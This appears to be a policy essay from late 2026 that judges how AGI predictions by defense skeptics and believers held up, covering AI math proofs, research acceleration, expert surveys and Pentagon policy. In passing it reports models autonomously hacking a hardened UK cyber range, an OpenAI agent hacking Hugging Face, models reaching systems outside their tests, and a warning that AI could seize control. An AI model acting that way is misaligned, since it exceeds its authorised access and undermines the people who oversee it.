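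Musk's 2024 prediction is the only one about AGI or something like it whose deadline has fully passed. Believers tend to give earlier dates than skeptics, so they have had more chances to be wrong, and Musk's one failure is weak evidence about the others. *AI 2027* notes that 2027 was the year its authors considered most likely and that their median dates were somewhat later, so a 2027 without AGI wouldn't by itself refute them.

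Blumenthal was repeating other people's predictions. The early end of the range he cited passed in September 2025 without AGI, and the late end is September 2027. But he also said AGI was "here and now", which was wrong in 2024 by any demanding definition.

Horowitz and Kahn are harder to score because they described the models of the time. The weaknesses they listed were shallow reasoning, brittle generalization, hallucinations, and a lack of long-term memory, continual learning and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking). The claim about shallow reasoning was already doubtful when they wrote, because experimental models from OpenAI and Google had reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in July 2025. By late 2026 it was untenable for the best models. They still have a point about hallucinations, as the false report about the Chinese ship suggests.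 The results of 2026 reveal little about memory, because an agent can finish a two-day project by keeping notes and retain nothing from it a month later.

### Proofs and break-ins

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence of better reasoning, because a computer can check the answer. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

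Twelve days later, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version was ready the next day. OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, until then probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

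AI now clearly does more than repeat what people already know. But it is unusually well suited to problems with checkable answers, and the successes a company announces don't show how many other problems its models failed to solve.

Cyberattacks are closer to what worries defense officials. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practicing attacks. The institute had strengthened this one's defenses and planted no way in, but both models took it over without human help in every run they completed, doing original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded on this range. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first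 model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

The conditions favored the attackers. The models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A security team might have noticed the intrusion and shut it down.

Most of this is consistent with Weisiger's view, since he expected AGI to be good at hacking and argued mainly about the limits. He also expected countries' existing protections against human hackers to partly work against AGI. The British result is evidence against that, because hardening alone did not stop the models when nobody was watching. But the result is not evidence about air-gapped systems, and one company's network is very different from a country's.

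The price may matter more than the success rate. If other networks were as easy to break into as this one, an attacker could go after 10,000 of them for about $1.7 million, roughly the price of one cruise missile. The scarcity of skilled hackers, who can work on only so many targets at once, is now a much weaker reason to doubt that cyberattacks could disable a country. But the attacker would still have to keep the systems down while thousands of people, with AI of their own, worked to restore them.

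### AI that does AI research

Whether AGI is close depends heavily on how much AI can speed up its own development. Three reports from late 2026 measured this in different ways.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished the research tasks its staff gave them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

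The tasks are real, so the result is more informative than most benchmarks, but the staff chose which tasks to give the agents. The doubling understates the agents' improvement if the staff gave them harder work as the models improved, and overstates it if the staff got better at picking suitable tasks.

If the typical task took three hours, Ord's formula for how success falls with task length implies that agents with a 46 percent success rate would have a 50 percent chance at tasks of about two hours and 40 minutes, and a 90 percent chance only at tasks of about 25 minutes. The best models often finish programming jobs that would take a person a day or more, so they seem to be much better at clearly specified jobs than at the ordinary work of a research lab. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly estimates that models can handle software tasks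 around 20 times as long when the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas.

Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tested something closer to judgment in *TasteVal*. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions, so programming skill should not have affected the comparison much. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. Experiments that cost the experts $1,000 in computing would have cost the model about $435.

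TasteVal found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was smooth, the best model in December 2025 needed more than four times as much computing as the best expert. Eight tasks are a small sample, and the model didn't have to decide which research questions were worth asking. Still, Goldfarb and Lindsay had argued that cheap prediction makes human judgment more valuable, and choosing a good experiment is part of what people usually mean by judgment. Lindsay would answer that he means judgment to include goals, values and morals. TasteVal provides no evidence about those, but it suggests that the part of judgment only people can supply is shrinking.

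METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This estimate rested mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speedup. When METR included other developers' models, the factor fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

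METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. As *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out, METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, where researchers told METR they saw only "signs of life".

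Kinniment and colleagues tested public models themselves instead of relying on a company's internal data, and they also concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. Skeptics can still argue that the hardest parts of AI research require people, but it is harder to argue that the research is proceeding at its old pace.

### Experts who expect a longer wait

The best evidence on the skeptics' side comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's forecasts of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

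That assumption excludes any chance that the milestone takes longer or never happens, so the panel's unconditional dates would be later still. The word "every" also makes the dates later, since one lagging profession would be enough to delay the milestone. The panel may therefore expect AI to transform most office work long before 2050. It also answered in April and May, before the proofs, the British cyber result and METR's assessment of Anthropic. Webster had noted the year before that AI consistently advanced faster than experts forecast. The panel's forecasts are good evidence that informed people disagree widely about timing, but they are already somewhat out of date.

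In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June, the panel's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. If such an event did happen, the experts thought there was an even chance it would come by 2035. Their most common worries were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

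The experts also put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 percent if progress to 2030 is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. Someone who accepts the panel's late date for AGI therefore still has reason to support the modest planning that Mitre asked for.

### Who changed their minds

The *AI 2027* forecasters have publicly revised their views more often than anyone else in this debate, and in both directions. Around January 2026, they forecast automated coding for the early 2030s and superintelligence for about 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable targets had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. They raised this to about 75 percent as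 more data came in.

They then began to move their dates earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

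The largest revision came five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They count this milestone as reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The expert panel's median for a similar milestone is at least 20 years later.

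Their reasoning deserves some caution. From METR's figures they estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given this less than a 4 percent chance. They responded partly by keeping the model and selecting the runs that matched the new figure, which gave a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. A model that has just failed badly is a weak guide to the following year, and METR itself would not have been surprised if the true speedup had been only 1.3. But the model had underestimated AI, even though skeptics had accused them of exaggeration.

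Other forecasters moved the same way:

- Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, said that AI systems might plausibly seize control within six to twelve months, though he stressed how uncertain this was. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes Christiano's warning and says he is shortening his own timelines too.
- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting.
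- A METR researcher made predictions in January about AI's programming skills during 2026 and found them much too conservative a month later, as she recounts in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*.
- The Redwood Research author had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, and now expects it to be a decent amount faster.

Croxton (2026) reported in the November 19 Defense One article *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year, because AI was speeding up research in a potentially runaway loop.

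None of the people on that list is a national security skeptic. They all took AGI seriously beforehand, so their revisions are better evidence that the news was surprising than that it persuaded doubters. Among the 2023 witnesses, Wang came closest to converting. Twenty months after he called AGI a distraction, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which treats superintelligence as a possible reason for great powers to sabotage each other. Three months later, he left Scale AI to lead Meta's effort to build superintelligence. He may have changed his mind about the technology, but his interests had also changed.

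### Which claims have failed

The evidence refutes the claim that AI progress had stalled. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the best models of 2023 could do software tasks that take people a few minutes. About three years later, the best models could do tasks that take a full working day, roughly a hundredfold increase. Progress also seems to have sped up. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that task length doubled about every three and a half months among models released in 2025, compared with every seven months over the longer trend. The estimate covers only programming tasks, which labs work especially hard on, so it may overstate progress elsewhere, but even half that pace would not be a stall.

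The trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down, which skeptics often cite, is also out of date because it used tools from early 2025. Newer tools speed them up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), although METR no longer considers that kind of trial reliable enough to measure the size of the speedup.

The prediction of slow adoption has been much more accurate. Most US businesses still weren't using AI in late 2026. Models could prove the Unique Games Conjecture while offices still worked much as they had in 2023, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected. But their claim was about decades, and only a few years have passed.

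Whether AGI would be decisive against a great power remains unresolved, since nobody has used it against one. In 2026, AI hacking became far more dangerous, which favors Aschenbrenner, but the war in Ukraine still depended mainly on factories and countermeasures, which favors Weisiger.

Predictions about when AGI will arrive are also unresolved, and a few more years without it would give the skeptics only modest support. Suppose Lindsay's "approximately zero" means one chance in 1,000 each year, and a believer puts the chance at 20 percent each year. A year without AGI is nearly certain on Lindsay's view and 80 percent likely on the believer's, so it would favor Lindsay's view by only about 1.25 to 1. Five such years would favor it by about 3 to 1. If AGI arrived in any one year, that would favor the believer's view by 200 to 1.

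His definition is so strict that his prediction is unlikely to be proven wrong even if AI keeps improving fast. An AI that could do nearly every office job but was still worse than people at a few things would not prove him wrong, though it would prove Mahmoudian wrong if it came before July 2028. A defense ministry would have to deal with such an AI either way.

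## How much influence the skeptics kept

By December 2026 the Pentagon was doing much of what most skeptics had recommended, though there is little evidence that they caused these policies. It was asking for tens of billions of dollars for drones, and more than half its staff had used its new chatbots. But most security professionals who worked on AI expected AGI within a decade, and Congress had ordered the Pentagon to plan for it.

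### What security professionals expect

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked national security professionals more than 70 questions about AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports the answers of 111 people who responded between April 30 and July 15. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government. The median respondent had ten years of government experience.

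In this group, 63 percent thought "AGI-like" systems would exist by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035, with superintelligence following about five years later. Very few of them can have shared Lindsay's near-zero odds. But the result is less damaging to the marathoners, who mainly doubt that AGI will arrive by 2030. Someone who expects it in 2032 could share that doubt and still think Washington should start preparing.

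The respondents also worried about losing control of AI. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but they disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the probability at 15 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 75 percent or more. One in four saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050.

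Of those who answered both questions, 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That group could include both people who think catastrophe is likely and people who estimate the risk at 2 percent but would accept only 1 percent.

These figures may not represent the view of the whole profession. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey and was IST's partner in the project. That doesn't make the answers wrong, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which doesn't campaign for such limits, helped refine the questions. But more than 93 percent of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who chose that work and agreed to answer 70 questions about it may well take AGI more seriously than the average national security professional. Even in a random sample of 111 people, the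 63 percent figure would have a margin of error of about nine points.

IST also had no comparable earlier survey, so its results can't show whether skepticism had been declining. IST received the last answers six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and the same people might have been more worried in August.

The respondents sounded much more like the skeptics on how to use AI. They thought the main obstacles to military AI were a workforce that doesn't understand it, badly organized data and slow procurement, which is close to the list Horowitz and Kahn had given a year earlier. Given a choice, they would not have made highly autonomous general-purpose systems the priority. Many security professionals apparently reject the skeptics' claim about timing but accept their claim about priorities.

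They also wanted firm limits on what AI may do without a person:

| Proposed limit | Share in favor |
| --- | --- |
| Only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not control nuclear command systems by itself | 89% |
| No autonomous military action | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal force without human authorization | 56% |
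| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Policy has followed these respondents more closely on nuclear weapons than on the other issues. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it left out a proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. Meanwhile the Army was planning ECHOTRIBBLE, a program of AI agents that would disable targets on enemy networks. About two thirds of these respondents might want to ban it.

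The survey gives some support to the complaint that officials can't check what AI companies tell them. Respondents agreed that the government lacks its own capacity to test AI systems. In the foreword, retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and IST chief executive Philip Reiner add that the labs face more uncertainty about losing control than they have publicly admitted.

### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

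Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* describes a larger survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank and membership organization. The survey asked foreign policy experts how they expected the world to look in 2035. Its results bear more on the decisiveness claim than on the timing claim, which IST's results mostly address.

The experts split almost evenly on who would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Forty-six percent expected that ability to remain with a few actors, while 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Brandt and Segal think the first camp expects better models to keep requiring more data and computing power, and the second expects some breakthrough to make them smaller and cheaper.

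If the 54 percent are right, no country could keep a monopoly on frontier AI for long, as Horowitz has argued. But Aschenbrenner could accept their forecast, because he thinks a lead of a year or two would be enough to disarm a rival, and a country could gain and use such a lead well before 2035.

The experts agreed far more about the labs. Almost 70 percent expected frontier labs to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, and 75 percent expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over governments. One of their top concerns was regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the officials meant to oversee them. Only 5 percent thought domestic institutions such as courts and regulators would keep up with AI. More than 70 percent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change.

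Skeptics such as Lindsay and the AI Now Institute worry about the labs' power, but so do many people who expect superintelligence. Either believing or disbelieving OpenAI's claims about AGI can lead someone to fear that the company will control its regulators, so agreement on this point is not much of a victory for either side.

### An AGI committee under another name

On July 31, 2025, U.S. Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. By December, House and Senate negotiators had put a similar body into the fiscal 2026 defense act and renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

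The committee still has to work on AGI, even though the term was removed from its name. The full text in AGORA directs members to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from frontier models to chips that imitate the brain. They must also assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI and develop ways to defend against it. DefenseScoop still used the old description in its headline, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*.

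Much of the rest of the law would suit a skeptic. The committee must consider how AI would affect training and doctrine, how much money and staff it would need, and how a commander could override it. It must also set measurable goals, which would help address the complaint that nobody can tell whether an AGI program has worked. The law is close to what Mitre asked the Senate for, since it requires planning and doesn't fund a race.

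The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services sit on it. Members this senior can get things done if they are interested, but they have very little time. Congress required them to meet only once every three months, and the committee's authority expires at the end of 2027. If it started on time and met only as often as required, it would meet about seven times.

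Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee, and the public record doesn't establish whether he did. Four weeks before the deadline, Senator Jim Banks wrote to him to stress how much the committee mattered for competition with China, according to the senator's office in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks asked for a staff briefing on the Pentagon's plans within 60 days. LawAI considered the letter encouraging because the committee could easily stall among the Pentagon's many priorities unless a few members of Congress kept asking about it.

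Some lawmakers wanted to go further. The House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment, dated June 16, 2026, that would make the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer responsible for preparing the department "for the national security implications of artificial general intelligence". A permanent duty for an office with its own staff would probably achieve more than a committee of busy officials that expires in 2027. The amendment's supporters evidently did not think AGI was too vague a term to put into law.

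### The order, the accord and the task force

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the order on the "super intelligence" label. Stanciuc notes that it exempted old rules, contracts and grants. The order gave no agency a new task related to AGI.

The same day, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks that it asks of companies that build frontier models:

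1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keeps them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

No part of the accord is legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

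The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached systems outside their tests. Those incidents seem to explain the accord better than either side's arguments about AGI. Its checks apply to particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, whether or not a model counts as AGI. This fits the skeptics' view that AGI is a poor trigger. But skeptics who distrust the labs got little from the accord, because it does not require the government to test anything.

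A few days later, on October 4, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate federal AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members Trump named, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group was to consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, and report to Trump and his chief of staff. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the group had formally adopted its charter by mid-October.

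The group's membership suggests that the White House does not see AI mainly as a security matter, even though it put an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy. Most of those named work on consumer protection, personnel or technology. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, describes Clayton's new job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

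Official assessments of China are also compatible with both sides' views. In March 2025, US intelligence agencies judged that China wanted to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. A marathoner could accept that judgment, because influence can come from selling and using AI as well as from inventing it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a December 2025 Pentagon report that found China's best models catching up with American ones, and Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap at about 3 points in 2026, down from 17 in 2023. A skeptic would take this as evidence that leads in AI don't last, while a sprinter would take it as a reason to hurry.

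### Skeptics in and out of office

Horowitz and Martell had more direct power over military AI before the current debate than during it. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities and led the January 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Martell ran the Pentagon's AI office. Both left in 2024, while Joe Biden was president, so their departures don't show that the Trump administration rejected their views. Horowitz returned to the University of Pennsylvania. Martell later became chief technology officer of Lockheed Martin, the largest American defense contractor. He can affect what the Pentagon buys from that position, but he no longer decides what it may use.

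Some of Horowitz's work may not last. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the president ordered the Pentagon in a June 2026 memorandum to rewrite Directive 3000.09 and adopt frontier models faster. Faster adoption is close to what Horowitz and Kahn had wanted. Whether Horowitz would like the new directive depends on how much human judgment it requires before a weapon fires.

Cameron Stanley now has Martell's old job. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that he wanted to explain how his office was equipping the Pentagon's most demanding users. Ro Khanna, the panel's senior Democrat, had asked witnesses about AGI in 2023.

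Sacks and Sriram Krishnan had the best access to the president of anyone who publicly dismissed imminent AGI, and Sacks was still advising Trump on AI in September 2026. But by then Trump was telling audiences that whoever won "Super Intelligence" would win, which is much closer to what the skeptics had warned against than to anything Sacks wrote about GPT-5.

Believers in AGI also lost government jobs. Ben Buchanan, whom Webster counts as a sprinter, left the White House when Biden's term ended. But the lab leaders hardly needed such jobs to get the president's attention. Amodei and Musk signed the accord at his table, and academic skeptics have no comparable access.

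### Vocabulary

The skeptics' influence over vocabulary peaked in 2025, when the White House left the term AGI out of its action plan and Congress removed it from the committee's name. Nobody has published an account of why the negotiators changed the name. They may have agreed with CNAS that the term was a distraction, or wanted a name that also covered advanced AI short of AGI. Congress made the change after GPT-5 disappointed people, but it kept AGI in the committee's duties, so the timing doesn't settle the question.

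After that the skeptics lost ground, as the government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. CNAS, which had told Washington in July 2025 to stop obsessing over AGI, later published *Superpowers and AGI*. The title presents AGI as a proper subject for strategists, but it is weaker evidence that CNAS changed its mind, because CNAS had already published commentaries that contradicted each other.

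### Budgets

The skeptics appeared to have the most influence on budgets. The Pentagon requested funding for drones and computing, and Congress funded no Manhattan Project for AGI. But private investment in AGI and the war in Ukraine explain these decisions more simply than the skeptics' essays do.

### Deployment

The Pentagon has also adopted AI quickly, as most skeptics wanted. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* quotes Hegseth telling senators about the advantage AI brings to jobs such as choosing targets, which is an argument for AI that already works. Collins reports that the GenAI.mil Task Force began in May 2026 as a 180-day pilot led by two captains. Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the fall, and two months later the project's leaders set deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent's (2026)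 *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The skeptics who worried about reliability have had much less success. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, the Pentagon stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A month later, the office that oversees its responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions, according to a GAO finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A fully staffed office might still have missed the false report about the Chinese ship, which is the kind of mistake Martell warned about in 2023.

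The order of events also makes it hard to credit Horowitz and Kahn with the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI. Their article came out in September 2025, two months after the AI Action Plan required agencies to give frontier language models to employees whose work could benefit and the Pentagon signed its agreements with four labs. The article may have reassured officials who were already doing this, or helped them defend it to others. Horowitz could also have influenced adoption earlier, through his years in the Pentagon and the officials he worked with there, but there is rarely public evidence of such influence.

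Evidence that the skeptics persuaded officials would have to come from inside the government, such as drafts, emails or officials' own accounts of why they changed their minds. The deputy defense secretary has to send Congress the steering committee's findings by January 31, 2027 and publish the unclassified part. If the committee has done its work, that part will show whether it expects AGI, how soon, and whose research it relied on.
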